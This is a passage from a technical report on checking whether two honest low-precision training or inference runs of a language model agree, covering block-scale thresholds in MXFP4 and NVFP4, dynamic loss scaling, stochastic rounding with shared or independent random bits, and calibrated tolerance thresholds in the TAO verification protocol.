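A format's name does not fully specify the procedure, because the OCP specification allows other scale rules. The two rules above give scales that differ by a factor of two when an MXFP4 block's maximum is between 6 and 8, between 12 and 16, and so on. If maxima are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the scales differ for 42% of MXFP4 blocks and 19% of MXFP8 blocks with E4M3 elements. NVIDIA's published rules for NVFP4 also differ. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* rounds block scales to the nearest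 E4M3 number, while NVIDIA's *Block Scaling* rounds them up.

Hardware can also restrict the choice of scale. NVIDIA's *FP8 Blockwise Scaling* describes an older scheme with blocks of 128 values. The scales can be any FP32 number on Hopper GPUs, but must be powers of two on the newer Blackwell GPUs.

Even two programs that follow the same rule can choose different scales. A natural way to round a scale up to a power of two is to compute its base-2 logarithm and round that up. For a scale just above 2¹⁰, the true logarithm is slightly more than 10, but FP32 may round it to exactly 10. The program then chooses 2¹⁰ instead of 2¹¹. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by working directly on the scale's bits.

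### A tiny difference that changes the scale

Suppose both runs use MXFP4 with the OCP rule, and a block's maximum is 7.999 in the first run and 8.001 in the second. In the first run, the largest power of two below the maximum is 4, so the scale is 4/4 = 1 and 7.999 becomes 6. In the second, that power is 8, so the scale is 8/4 = 2, and 8.001/2 rounds to 4, which decodes to 8. The difference between the two maxima grows from 0.002 to 2.

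The new scale also affects values on which the runs agreed. If another value in the block is 0.6 in both runs, the first run rounds it to 0.5, while the second divides it by 2 and rounds the resulting 0.3 to 0.5, which decodes to 1.0. For values from a bfloat16 tensor, a single flip of the maximum from 7.96875 to 8 is enough to change the scale.

The first run can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the second can represent 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. Values between 0.25 and 0.75, between 1.25 and 1.75, or above 7 round to different numbers in the two runs, and the rest round to the same number. If the block's values are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the 31 values other than the maximum also change.

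Mishra and colleagues round the scale up, which moves the threshold from 8 to 6 and protects the maximum, because 5.999 and 6.001 both become 6. But the scale still doubles at the threshold, so 0.6 becomes 0.5 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

### Why powers of two are special

Multiplying by a power of two changes a number's exponent and leaves its significand alone. The spacing between representable numbers grows by the same factor, and so do the midpoints. Rounding therefore gives the same result whether it comes before or after the multiplication:

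fl(2ᵏ × x) = 2ᵏ × fl(x)

With three significand bits, 6.5 rounds to 6, and twice 6.5 is 13, which rounds to 12, or twice 6. Rounding does not preserve factors that are not powers of two in this way. For example, three times 6.5 is 19.5, which rounds to 20, while three times 6 is 18.

The rule fails at the two ends of the range. At the top, one side of the equation can overflow while the other does not. At the bottom, numbers lose significand bits as they become subnormal. The smallest positive FP16 number is 2⁻²⁴, so 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 2 × 2⁻²⁴. If it is doubled before rounding, it becomes 3 × 2⁻²⁴, which FP16 can represent exactly.

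A scale change does much more harm in MXFP4 than in MXFP8. Away from the top of the range, doubling the scale affects only values that become subnormal. In MXFP8 with E4M3 elements, those are values smaller than about 1/14,000 of the block's maximum. In MXFP4, they include everything below a quarter or a third of the maximum, depending on the scale rule.

The rule also lets GPU programs apply a power-of-two scale at different points without changing the result. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) tested this on an NVIDIA RTX 5080 by comparing a kernel that applies the scales directly to the terms of a dot product with one that applies them after the sum. Over 65,536 random blocks for each order of addition, the two kernels agreed bit for bit when the scales stayed within a proven safe range. Outside that range, they differed on 99.8% of blocks.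 In one block, the first kernel returned infinity and the second returned about 3.3 × 10³⁸.

None of the random blocks fell near the first point of disagreement, so random tests could not have found the edge of that range, and the paper relies on a proof instead. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses power-of-two scales for 8-bit integers to make different kernels agree.

### Rare large jumps and frequent small ones

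A power-of-two scale has one threshold at which it changes each time the block's maximum doubles. An E4M3 scale has eight, because E4M3 has eight significands for each exponent, as *Golden Ruler* (2026) notes in its comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4. If two runs' maxima differ by a small fraction δ and are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic axis, the chance that a block's scale differs between the runs is about 1.4δ in MXFP4 and 11.5δ in NVFP4. For δ = 2⁻²⁰, the scale differs in about one block in 730,000 in MXFP4 and one in 91,000 in NVFP4.

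NVFP4 scales change in smaller steps, of 7–12.5% instead of a factor of two. The table compares one scale change in each format, using the OCP rule for MXFP4 and round-to-nearest with a tensor scale of 1 for NVFP4.

| Value before rounding | MXFP4, maximum 7.999 | MXFP4, maximum 8.001 | NVFP4, maximum 6.374 | NVFP4, maximum 6.376 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block scale | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.125 |
| The maximum | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.75 |
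| 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

In MXFP4, the larger values below the maximum stay the same because the two sets of representable numbers overlap. In NVFP4, every value in the table changes, and one of them (1.4) also moves to a different element. A smaller jump in the scale therefore does not necessarily disturb the block less overall.

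Scale changes also cause a larger share of the total discrepancy in NVFP4 than in MXFP4. If the values are normally distributed and every value in a block differs between the runs by about the same amount, scale changes cause roughly 4% of changed values in MXFP4 and a little over half in NVFP4. Ordinary rounding flips cause the rest. These are estimates from the formats' rules, and real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

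If a tensor's maximum differs between the runs, NVFP4's tensor scale can differ too, which slightly shifts every decoded value and can make any block scale round differently. According to NVIDIA's *NVFP4*, GPUs that exchange parts of a tensor first compute a shared maximum, so one value on one GPU can affect all of them. NVFP4 also gives weights a shared scale for each 16 × 16 square by default, so changing one of these scales affects 256 weights.

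MXFP8 has no tensor scale, but each value can belong to two blocks, one along its row and one along its column, because training uses many tensors both ways. NVIDIA's *MXFP8* explains that the software has to quantize each version directly from the original values. A verifier who compares stored elements must compare the same version from both runs.

### Discrepancies that come in groups

A simple statistical test might count how many values differ between two runs and reject the prover if the count is too high. The right limit depends on how much the count varies between honest runs. If values change independently and 100 changes are typical, the standard deviation is about 10, and a count of 160 or more would occur about once in 50 million honest comparisons.

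Now suppose that values change in groups of 16, as they nearly do when an NVFP4 scale changes. The average count is still 100, but it comes from about six scale changes, and the standard deviation is 40. About 10% of the time, there are ten or more scale changes, so the count reaches 160 and a verifier who assumed independence would accuse an honest prover.

If each event changes c values, the variance of the count is c times what it would be if the values changed independently. Checking more values from the same blocks adds little information, because their changes share a cause. The verifier should treat the block as the unit of analysis, compare scales first, and count flips only in blocks where the scales agree. With tensor-wide scaling, the unit is the whole tensor, and thousands of elements may provide little more information than one.

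### What has been measured

No published study appears to have measured how far apart two honest FP8, MXFP8 or NVFP4 runs are on different hardware. The above account of scale changes therefore relies on the formats' rules. The arithmetic in its examples is exact, but the frequencies it gives depend on assumptions about how values and differences are distributed.

The closest studies don't measure how shared scale factors change the discrepancy between honest runs. Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs in bfloat16, and *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) tests matrix products with bfloat16 inputs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes bfloat16, FP32 and FP8 with tensor-wide scales among its settings on AMD's MI350X GPU. *DiFR* includes honest runs on two GPU types, but it treats an 8-bit cache as a deviation that the verifier should detect.

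Du and colleagues switched a model's output layer from bfloat16 to E4M3 on a single NVIDIA L4 GPU, and 70% of the outputs in one comparison changed. Where outputs diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was 2.4 times the typical FP16 disturbance for TinyLlama and 4.8 times for a Qwen model. FP8 rounding can therefore overturn larger gaps than FP16 rounding can. But these results mostly reflect quantization error, much of which two FP8 runs with the same scales would share.

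Some discrepancy between hardware types is likely. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making MXFP4 training bitwise identical across platforms, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X both support MXFP4 directly. The OCP specification defines what the stored bits mean but leaves the precision and order of the sums to each manufacturer. The next layer's maxima depend on those sums, so small differences in them can push a scale over a threshold.

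### Loss scaling and skipped steps

Loss scaling keeps small FP16 gradients from rounding to zero by applying one factor, S, to an entire training step. The software multiplies the loss by S before computing gradients and divides the gradients by S before updating the weights. Bfloat16 training rarely needs loss scaling, but Qi and colleagues recommend returning to FP16 for reinforcement learning, which would make the technique common again.

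A fixed power-of-two loss scale makes verification almost no harder. Away from the ends of the range, it multiplies every gradient exactly and changes no rounding decision. Near the bottom of the range, it keeps some small gradients from rounding to zero. Without scaling, both runs would lose the values of these gradients entirely but agree on them exactly. With scaling, the gradients are nonzero and can differ between runs, so loss scaling reduces quantization error but slightly increases honest discrepancy.

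Many programs adjust S during training. As Qi and colleagues describe, dynamic loss scaling raises S after a number of steps without overflow and lowers it as soon as a gradient overflows. Implementations normally skip that step's weight update, because infinite gradients would ruin the weights. The repeated increases in S push the gradients towards FP16's upper limit, where a tiny difference has the largest effect.

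FP16's largest finite number is 65,504, and values of 65,520 or more round to infinity. Suppose the largest scaled gradient is 65,519 in one run and 65,521 in the other. The first run stores 65,504 and updates its weights. The second gets infinity, skips the update and lowers S. The two runs now differ by a training step, although their gradients were nearly equal.

Such a disagreement should be uncommon. If the two runs' largest gradients differ by 1% and are equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to fall anywhere in a factor-of-two range around the limit, one run will skip the step and the other won't in about 1.4% of such steps. But the effect of a disagreement is large compared with rounding noise. In the 50-step spot-check by Nguyen and colleagues, a fully skipped segment scores 1. One skipped step would score about 0.02 if all steps moved the weights in the same direction, and about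 0.14 if their directions were unrelated.

The runs also continue with different values of S. Changing S by a factor of two barely affects the gradients, because of the power-of-two rule, but it can change the timing of the next overflow. One run may therefore skip a later step that the other performs.

### What the prover should record

The prover should declare the element and scale formats, the shape and direction of the blocks, and the exact rule for computing a scale, including how the scale is rounded. For NVFP4, the prover also has to declare the random signs that NVIDIA's recipe uses to spread out large values before some matrix products. The recipe also rounds gradients stochastically, which requires a record of the random bits.

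With delayed FP8 scaling, each checkpoint must include the history of maxima, the window length and any safety margin in the scale formula. NVIDIA's PyTorch version keeps five histories for each matrix product in a layer, three for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. At 1,024 FP32 entries each, the five histories take up about 20 kilobytes, tiny compared with the weights. If the GPUs do not share their maxima, the prover needs to save every GPU's histories.

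Block scales take more space, adding a quarter of a bit per value in MXFP8 and MXFP4 and half a bit in NVFP4, for every activation and gradient at every step. A prover whose hardware reproduces its results exactly could publish a hash of each step's scales during training and regenerate the scales only for segments the verifier selects. If the verifier replays a segment with the prover's scales, both runs round to the same set of numbers, and only ordinary rounding flips remain.

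For dynamic loss scaling, each checkpoint should include S and the number of steps since the last overflow. The prover should also log whether each step was skipped, which takes only one bit per step.

The verifier should check these records, because a dishonest prover could choose scales that distort the computation or mark a step as skipped to leave out a batch of data. The verifier should compute its own maxima during the replay and accept a scale that differs from its own only if its maximum is close enough to a threshold for an honest discrepancy to explain the mismatch. Similarly, it should accept a disputed skip only if its own largest scaled gradient is close to 65,520.

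## Stochastic rounding with independent and with shared random bits

Under round-to-nearest, two runs can store different numbers only if their values already differed before rounding. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, so two honest runs on identical hardware can store different numbers from the same value if they draw different random bits. Developers accept this randomness because its errors tend to cancel, whereas round-to-nearest can repeat the same error at every step.

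### How stochastic rounding works

Suppose x lies between two neighbouring representable numbers, a and a + s. Its fractional position between them is

q = (x − a)/s

Stochastic rounding returns a + s with probability q and a with probability 1 − q, so the expected result is a + qs, which is x. For example, 2.4 lies between the neighboring E2M1 values 2 and 3. Round-to-nearest always gives 2. Stochastic rounding gives 3 in 40% of cases and 2 in 60%, so the average result is 2.4. A value that the format can represent exactly has q = 0 and never changes.

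Chips usually round stochastically by adding a random number to the low-order bits and then cutting those bits off, as El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026) describe in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*. If the addition carries into the bits that remain, the value rounds up. The random number has a limited number of bits, so the average rounded value can be very slightly off.

A single stochastic result is less accurate than a round-to-nearest one. Its error can be almost s, while the round-to-nearest error is at most s/2. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, 2026) gives the mean square error as (x − a)(a + s − x), which equals s²q(1 − q). Averaged over all positions, this is s²/6, twice the s²/12 of round-to-nearest.

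### Why the larger error can be worth it

El Arar and colleagues illustrate the benefit by adding copies of π rounded to four digits. Round-to-nearest gives 3.142 every time, which is 0.00041 too large, so a sum of 10,000 copies is about 4.1 too large. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise, and the same sum is typically off by 0.05.

In general, the worst-case error of a sum of n terms grows in proportion to n under round-to-nearest, because all the errors can have the same sign. Under stochastic rounding, each error has mean zero regardless of the earlier errors, so the variances add and the total error grows in proportion to √n with high probability.

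Stochastic rounding also keeps a sum from getting stuck. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 a thousand times under round-to-nearest still gives 256. Under stochastic rounding, each addition has some chance of moving the sum up to the next bfloat16 value, and the expected result is the correct 1,256, though a single run is typically off by about 60.

In this example, stochastic rounding with different random bits reduces the error but increases the discrepancy between runs. Two round-to-nearest runs that add the numbers in this order both return 256, so their discrepancy is zero, but the result is 1,000 too low. Two stochastic runs both return values near 1,256 but typically differ by about 80.

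Training benefits in the same two ways. A gradient computed from a small batch of data is noisy but correct on average. Stochastic rounding preserves that average, while round-to-nearest can add a bias that persists from step to step. If the weights are stored in a small format, round-to-nearest also discards any update much smaller than the spacing, as it did with the ones added in the sum.

### Two runs with independent random bits

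Suppose two runs hold the same x and draw their random bits independently. They store different numbers if one rounds up and the other rounds down, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). For 2.4 in E2M1, that is 48%. The probability peaks at 50% halfway between two representable numbers and falls to zero at either of them. Averaged over all positions between them, it is one third.

Each disagreement has size s, so on average

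mean absolute discrepancy = s/3

mean square discrepancy = s²/3

The difference d between the two values before rounding does not appear in these formulas, so a verifier with exactly the same GPU, software and kernels as the prover would still disagree with it on a third of the values. A nonzero d only raises the mean square to s²/3 + d².

### Two runs with the same random bits

Each random draw sets a threshold, and a value rounds up if its fractional position is above the threshold. Two runs that draw the same bits for the same value use the same threshold. The result then switches from the lower to the upper number at one point between each pair of neighbouring representable numbers, and these switching points are s apart, like the midpoints in round-to-nearest.

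The two runs store different numbers only if a switching point lies between x and x + d. For d smaller than s, this happens with probability d/s, and the stored numbers then differ by s. The mean discrepancy is therefore d and the mean squared discrepancy is d·s, as with round-to-nearest.

In the earlier bfloat16 example, with values between 1 and 2 and d = 2⁻²⁰, about 2,731 of every 8,192 values differ when the two runs use independent random bits, and 1 differs when they share them. The table extends the comparison to other formats, without block scales.

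| Stored format | Share that differs, independent bits | Share that differs, shared bits | Root mean square, independent bits | Root mean square, shared bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,024 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8,192 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 131,072 | 0.072 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FP4 E2M1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.29 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

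Sharing the random bits reduces the root mean square discrepancy more in coarser formats, by a factor of about 18 in FP16 and more than 400 in E2M1.

A shared seed (the starting value a generator uses to produce its random bits) therefore brings the discrepancy back to the round-to-nearest level. The discrepancy is zero only if d is already zero, as when both runs use identical hardware and software and repeat exactly.

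The d/s rule fails for round-to-nearest when sums land exactly on a midpoint. Shared bits avoid this problem because the threshold in stochastic rounding is random, so the probability is d/s wherever x falls.

The benefit of a shared seed shrinks when values pass through many roundings. In the simplified model of successive layers used above for bfloat16, a difference of s/8,192 grows to nearly s after about five roundings with shared bits, as it does with round-to-nearest. After that, each rounding adds about s²/6 to the mean square difference with shared bits and s²/3 with independent bits, so the shared seed reduces the discrepancy by a factor of only about 1.4. A shared seed is therefore most useful where the two machines otherwise agree exactly, or where few roundings separate the committed checkpoint from the numbers the verifier compares.

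### Gradients in 4-bit training

In 4-bit training, developers mainly use stochastic rounding for gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports NVIDIA's tests of which tensors benefit from it. When NVIDIA trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, training was stable with stochastic rounding of the gradients but diverged when it was applied to the activations or the weights. The 12-billion-parameter model converged properly only with stochastic rounding of the gradients in both matrix products of the backward pass (the computation of gradients from output back to input). The final recipe rounds weights and activations to nearest.

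The forward pass of such a run contains no random rounding, so a verifier can compare the loss and activations at the first replayed step without knowing any random bits. The gradients at that step, and everything after the first weight update, depend on those bits.

If the values in an NVFP4 block are roughly normally distributed and both runs use the same scales, two copies of the same gradients rounded with independent random bits differ by about a fifth of the gradients' typical size. With shared random bits, gradients that differed by 1% of that size before rounding would differ by about 6% of it after one rounding. Shared bits do not help where the runs use different block scales, because they then round to different sets of numbers.

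This recipe keeps the optimizer's weights in FP32, so a random difference in a gradient changes a weight slightly rather than by a whole 4-bit step. Over many training steps, these changes partly cancel because stochastic rounding is unbiased.

Tseng and colleagues measured how much stochastic rounding improves the trained model. They ran the forward pass in bfloat16 and computed the products in the backward pass in MXFP4. The OCP scale rule clips some values, which would bias the result even with stochastic rounding, so they first multiplied every value by 3/4. The product of two scaled tensors is on average 9/16 of the correct value, so they multiplied it by 16/9 at the end.

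They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and measured its perplexity, a prediction-error score where lower is better. All the MXFP4 runs in the table use a random Hadamard transform, which mixes values with random signs to spread out the very large ones.

| Backward pass | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.92 |
| MXFP4, round-to-nearest | 10.02 |
| MXFP4, stochastic rounding | 9.90 |

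Stochastic rounding closed the gap to BF16. In a shorter run of 42 billion tokens, the validation loss was 2.32 with stochastic rounding and 2.33 without it, and a 345-million-parameter model showed no difference. The bias from round-to-nearest seems to matter mainly in long runs, which are also the ones a verifier is most likely to want to check.

The proof that these gradients are correct on average requires independent random bits for the two tensors in each product. Suppose both tensors contain 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. With independent bits, the rounded product averages 6.25, which is correct. If both values used the same random bits, they would always round the same way, and the product would average 6.5. "Shared bits" must therefore mean that the prover and the verifier use the same long stream of random bits. Reusing one short stream for every tensor would make a run easier to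 repeat but would bias the products again.

### Stochastic rounding in the forward pass

Stochastic rounding helps less in the forward pass because a network's layers are not linear. Rounding 2.4 stochastically gives 2.4 on average, but squaring the rounded value gives 6 on average, while 2.4² is 5.76. The result is therefore wrong on average, and the larger error in each individual value remains. In *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026) say this argument is why round-to-nearest is usually preferred in the forward pass, but they find the argument too sweeping.

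They ran DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer language model, in software that rounds the result of every multiplication and addition to a chosen number of significand bits. They lowered the precision of one part of the model at a time and compared the model's perplexity with its perplexity at full precision. With 6 significand bits in the feed-forward blocks (the two matrix products that follow attention in each layer), stochastic rounding multiplied the perplexity by 1.15 and round-to-nearest multiplied it by 2.21. With 8 bits, the same number as bfloat16, the perplexity under stochastic rounding was within 0.3% of the full-precision value.

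The order reversed at the model's output, where the last matrix product computes the logits, and round-to-nearest did better. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro explain that noise from the feed-forward blocks mostly shifts all of the logits by the same amount, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged, whereas random rounding at the output disturbs each logit separately and so changes the probabilities. Using stochastic rounding in the feed-forward blocks and round-to-nearest at the output gave a perplexity 1.10 times that of the full-precision model.

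The feed-forward blocks benefit because they contain the longest sums, with 3,072 terms. At high precision, the worst-case error bound for such a sum under round-to-nearest is about 1,537 times the relative spacing. Under stochastic rounding, the error stays below 248 times the relative spacing with 95% probability. Actual errors are usually much smaller than either bound.

These results apply to hardware that rounds every partial sum to a few bits. GPUs normally keep partial sums in FP32, where rounding errors are tiny, so the case for stochastic rounding in ordinary inference is weaker than the perplexities suggest.

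Wang and Mahoney's conclusion about the forward pass differs from NVIDIA's. They analysed a two-layer linear network with stochastic rounding of the forward and backward values. When they averaged the weights over training, rounding only the forward values did not change the rate at which the best achievable error falls with computing power, but rounding the backward values did. Random errors in the forward pass average out in their network because it has no nonlinear layers, which may explain why their result differs from NVIDIA's, whose models diverged under the same rounding.

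Stochastic rounding inside a sum is much harder for a verifier to reproduce than stochastic rounding of a finished result. Two GPUs that group a sum differently compute different partial sums, so they make different rounding decisions even with the same random bits. The discrepancy would then be about as large as with independent bits.

The most common chips avoid this problem because, according to El Arar and colleagues, the stochastic rounding instructions on recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs convert finished values to a smaller format. Graphcore's processors can also stochastically round the results of additions and multiplications, so anyone verifying a run on them would need to match the order of operations as well as the random bits.

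### Weights stored only in bfloat16

Most training software keeps an FP32 copy of the weights so that small updates can accumulate. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025), Ozkara, Yu and Park drop this copy. They keep the weights, gradients and optimizer state in bfloat16 and round each weight update stochastically. The table compares validation perplexity for their method, standard mixed-precision training with FP32 weights, and bfloat16 training with round-to-nearest.

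| Model | bfloat16, stochastic rounding | Mixed precision | bfloat16, round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 350 million parameters | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 |
| GPT-2, 770 million | 12.63 | 12.83 | 15.28 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 10.22 | 10.31 | 11.67 |
| GPT-Neo, 6.7 billion | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 |

Stochastic rounding slightly outperformed mixed precision at every size, and at 6.7 billion parameters it used 21% less memory and processed 54% more text per second. Ozkara and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for each method. Stochastic rounding worked best with rates two to four times the usual ones. Mixed-precision training failed to converge at those rates for four of the five models. Higher learning rates help stochastic rounding because larger updates are less likely to be lost in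 the rounding noise.

To train on many GPUs, software often puts a full copy of the model on each one, averages the gradients across the GPUs, and applies the same update to every copy. If each GPU rounds that update with its own random bits, the copies drift apart. Ozkara and colleagues found that when this happened, training tended to diverge at high learning rates, and the final model was worse at lower rates. They fixed this by giving every GPU the same random state during the weight update.

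The copies can drift far apart because they all receive the same averaged gradient, so little besides weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) pulls them back together. If a third of the weights round differently at each step and the differences accumulate like a random walk, two copies of a weight are about 82 spacings apart after 20,000 steps, the length of the larger GPT-Neo runs. In bfloat16, that is between a third and two thirds of the weight's size. This estimate ignores weight decay and the smaller updates late in training, so the real drift is probably smaller.

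The copies on different GPUs are much like a prover and a verifier, except that the copies all receive identical averaged gradients. With shared bits, they therefore stay identical and d is zero. A verifier on different hardware computes slightly different gradients, so it would not match the prover exactly even with the same bits.

### Lost updates

Small weight updates are a hard case for verification because the rounding rule affects both the discrepancy and the evidence that any training took place. For a weight of about 0.02 stored in bfloat16 without an FP32 copy, the neighbouring representable numbers are 0.00012 apart. If the update is 10⁻⁶, round-to-nearest leaves the weight unchanged. Stochastic rounding moves it by a whole step with a probability of about 0.8%, so the average change equals the update.

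Suppose a verifier's updates differ from the prover's by 1%. The table shows the expected result for a million such weights after one step. The last column gives the score that Nguyen and colleagues use, which is 1 for a skipped step.

| Rounding of the weights | Weights that move in each run | Weights that differ between runs | Score of an honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
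| Stochastic, shared bits | 8,192 | 82 | 0.10 |
| Stochastic, independent bits | 8,192 | 16,250 | 1.41 |

Round-to-nearest discards both the update and the honest difference, so the two runs agree perfectly, but so would a prover who did nothing. Stochastic rounding keeps both. An honest run is then easy to tell from a skipped step if the two runs share random bits. With independent bits, an honest prover scores worse than one who skipped the step, because the random movements in the two runs mostly fall on different weights. Replaying more steps helps only slowly. Even if all the updates point in the same direction, an honest prover scores about 1.2 after 50 steps.

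The problem is much smaller at ordinary pretraining learning rates. Ozkara and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ for their largest model. An update of that size moves the same weight by more than four spacings, and an honest prover with independent bits scores about 0.16 after a single step.

Updates of around 10⁻⁶ are common in reinforcement learning. After every step, the software usually rounds the optimizer's FP32 weights to bfloat16 for the engine that generates answers. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* reports that, with round-to-nearest, only 0.4–0.5% of the bfloat16 weights of the Qwen3-1.7B model changed at each step. The updates still accumulate in the FP32 weights, but they reach the bfloat16 copy 50–150 steps late. In one test, a single step raised the FP32 model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 copy stayed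 at 19% for three steps.

A verifier who compared only the bfloat16 copies would find that about 99.5% of the weights matched after one step even if the prover had skipped that step. The verifier should therefore compare the FP32 weights or, if the run keeps none, the updates before rounding.

The paper proposes rounding the bfloat16 copy stochastically instead, which changes 2–15% of its weights per step. Most of these changes come from drawing new random bits, because the FP32 weights barely move in one step. The same percentage therefore roughly estimates how often a prover and a verifier with independent bits would disagree about a weight in the bfloat16 copy. It is below one third because the FP32 weights start exactly at bfloat16 values and many stay close to them.

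Even random differences that average zero can seriously harm training. When the engine that generated answers used the stochastically rounded copy but the training engine used the FP32 weights, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61% to 13% within 19 steps. Training was stable when both engines used the same rounded copy.

The paper also tests error feedback, which recovers lost updates without random bits. The software saves the rounding error of each weight and adds it back before the next rounding, so small updates accumulate until they change the weight. On two of the tasks, error feedback worked as well as stochastic rounding. A verifier would need no seed, but the prover would have to include the saved errors in each checkpoint, which adds 6.9 gigabytes for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

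Some provers have no reason to prevent lost updates. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, after rounding its weight matrices to FP8. With round-to-nearest and the optimizer's state retained, each update left about 99.7% of the weights unchanged. The validation loss still fell from 2.434 to about 2.421 after 256 updates, lower than the 2.427 reached with FP32 weights. With stochastic rounding, the loss rose to about 2.447, possibly because each random step in FP8 changes a weight by roughly 6–12%.

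The result depends on the stage of training. When Shang trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, stochastic rounding recovered 89–92% of the loss that round-to-nearest caused relative to FP32 weights. A verifier cannot infer the rounding rule from which rule would have been best for the model, so the prover has to declare it.

Shang's longer runs also suggest that comparing losses is a poor substitute for comparing weights. After 512 updates, the loss was 0.036–0.038 nats higher with stochastic rounding than with round-to-nearest, across three data orderings and two streams of random bits. Changing the random bits barely affected the loss, so a matching loss would be weak evidence that the prover had used the bits it declared.

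## Whether calibrated tolerances can absorb low-precision noise

A verifier can measure how large honest noise gets and pass any run whose discrepancy stays within that range. The prover can then keep its fastest kernels, the verifier can use whatever GPU it has, and neither has to record random bits or rounding decisions. A dishonest prover can still alter values within the accepted range, but this is harmless if the range is too narrow for any change that would benefit the prover.

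The best evidence for this approach comes from TAO, the protocol in which Yao and colleagues found calibrated thresholds far tighter than worst-case bounds.

### How TAO sets and tests its thresholds

TAO treats a model as a graph of 1,000 to 5,000 operators, such as matrix products and activation functions, and gives each operator its own thresholds. To set them, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four GPU types (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator and every pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative difference of each output value, sorted these differences, and read them off at 22 percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. The threshold is then

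threshold at percentile p = 3 × largest difference at percentile p over all inputs and GPU pairs

Using many percentiles stops a prover from pushing every value up to the largest difference ever seen.

If a challenger reruns the model and finds a difference above the thresholds, the two sides split the graph into parts. The challenger picks the first part whose output is out of range, and they repeat this until one operator remains. With two parts per round, the search takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger does 0.4 to 1.2 times the computation of one forward pass. The last operator is then checked either against a theoretical error bound or by a committee that reruns it and votes.

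The simulated attacker knew the weights, the input and the thresholds, and used gradients to find the changes to intermediate values that would best promote a chosen answer. Under the calibrated thresholds, none of the 1,250 attempts on each model succeeded. On the language model Qwen3-8B, up to 12.6% of attempts succeeded under the worst-case bound. Up to 2.4% still succeeded under a probabilistic version of the bound, which assumes that rounding errors partly cancel.

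The zero success rate is less reassuring for tokens that are nearly tied. The attacker on Qwen3-8B ranked the vocabulary by how far each token trailed the top one, then picked targets at random from each fifth. Even in the closest fifth, a typical target trailed by about 18 logits. With the safety factor of three, failed attacks still closed about 2 logits of that gap. A shift that large should replace the top token whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens often in ordinary text.

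Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between near-tied tokens. The rule helps with exact ties, but two logits can still be close enough to count as tied in one honest run and not in another.

All of these experiments used FP32 with round-to-nearest. Yao and colleagues turned off TF32, a faster NVIDIA mode that shortens the inputs to FP32 matrix products. They say that TAO can cover other number formats only if the prover declares them and someone recalibrates the thresholds. Most language models run in bfloat16 or lower precision, so the results show that the method can work, but not whether it works in the formats that providers use.

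### Where theoretical bounds stop working

The worst-case bound for a sum fails once the number of additions times the unit roundoff u reaches 1. Stochastic rounding doubles the largest error of one operation, so u doubles and the bound covers half as many additions.

| Format of the running sum | Additions at which the bound fails, round-to-nearest | Additions at which the bound fails, stochastic rounding |
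|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 16,777,216 | 8,388,608 |
| FP16 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| bfloat16 | 256 | 128 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 16 | 8 |

Matrix products in language models usually have thousands of terms, so the bound fails for any that keep their running sum in bfloat16.

The probabilistic bound can always be computed, but the actual error can exceed it. In the earlier example of adding 1 a thousand times to 256 in bfloat16, round-to-nearest gives a result that is 1,000 too low, while the bound is about 834 with the settings that Yao and colleagues use. The bound fails because it assumes that rounding errors average zero, and here every error is −1. Stochastic rounding satisfies this assumption, but it doubles u, which raises the bound to about 2,300, far above the typical error of 60.

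GPUs usually avoid the problem by adding in FP32 and rounding only the final sum to bfloat16. A worst-case bound then exists, but it is loose. For a product with 4,096 terms, where both inputs are roughly normally distributed, the FP32 additions introduce an error of at most about 1% of a typical result, and the final rounding adds at most 0.4%. The bound therefore allows two honest results to differ by almost 3%, or about four to seven bfloat16 steps. On real GPUs, most of these results would match exactly, and a few would differ by one step. NVIDIA's tensor cores also cut off low-order bits instead of rounding to nearest, so the standard bound does not strictly apply to them.

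### Percentiles when most differences are zero

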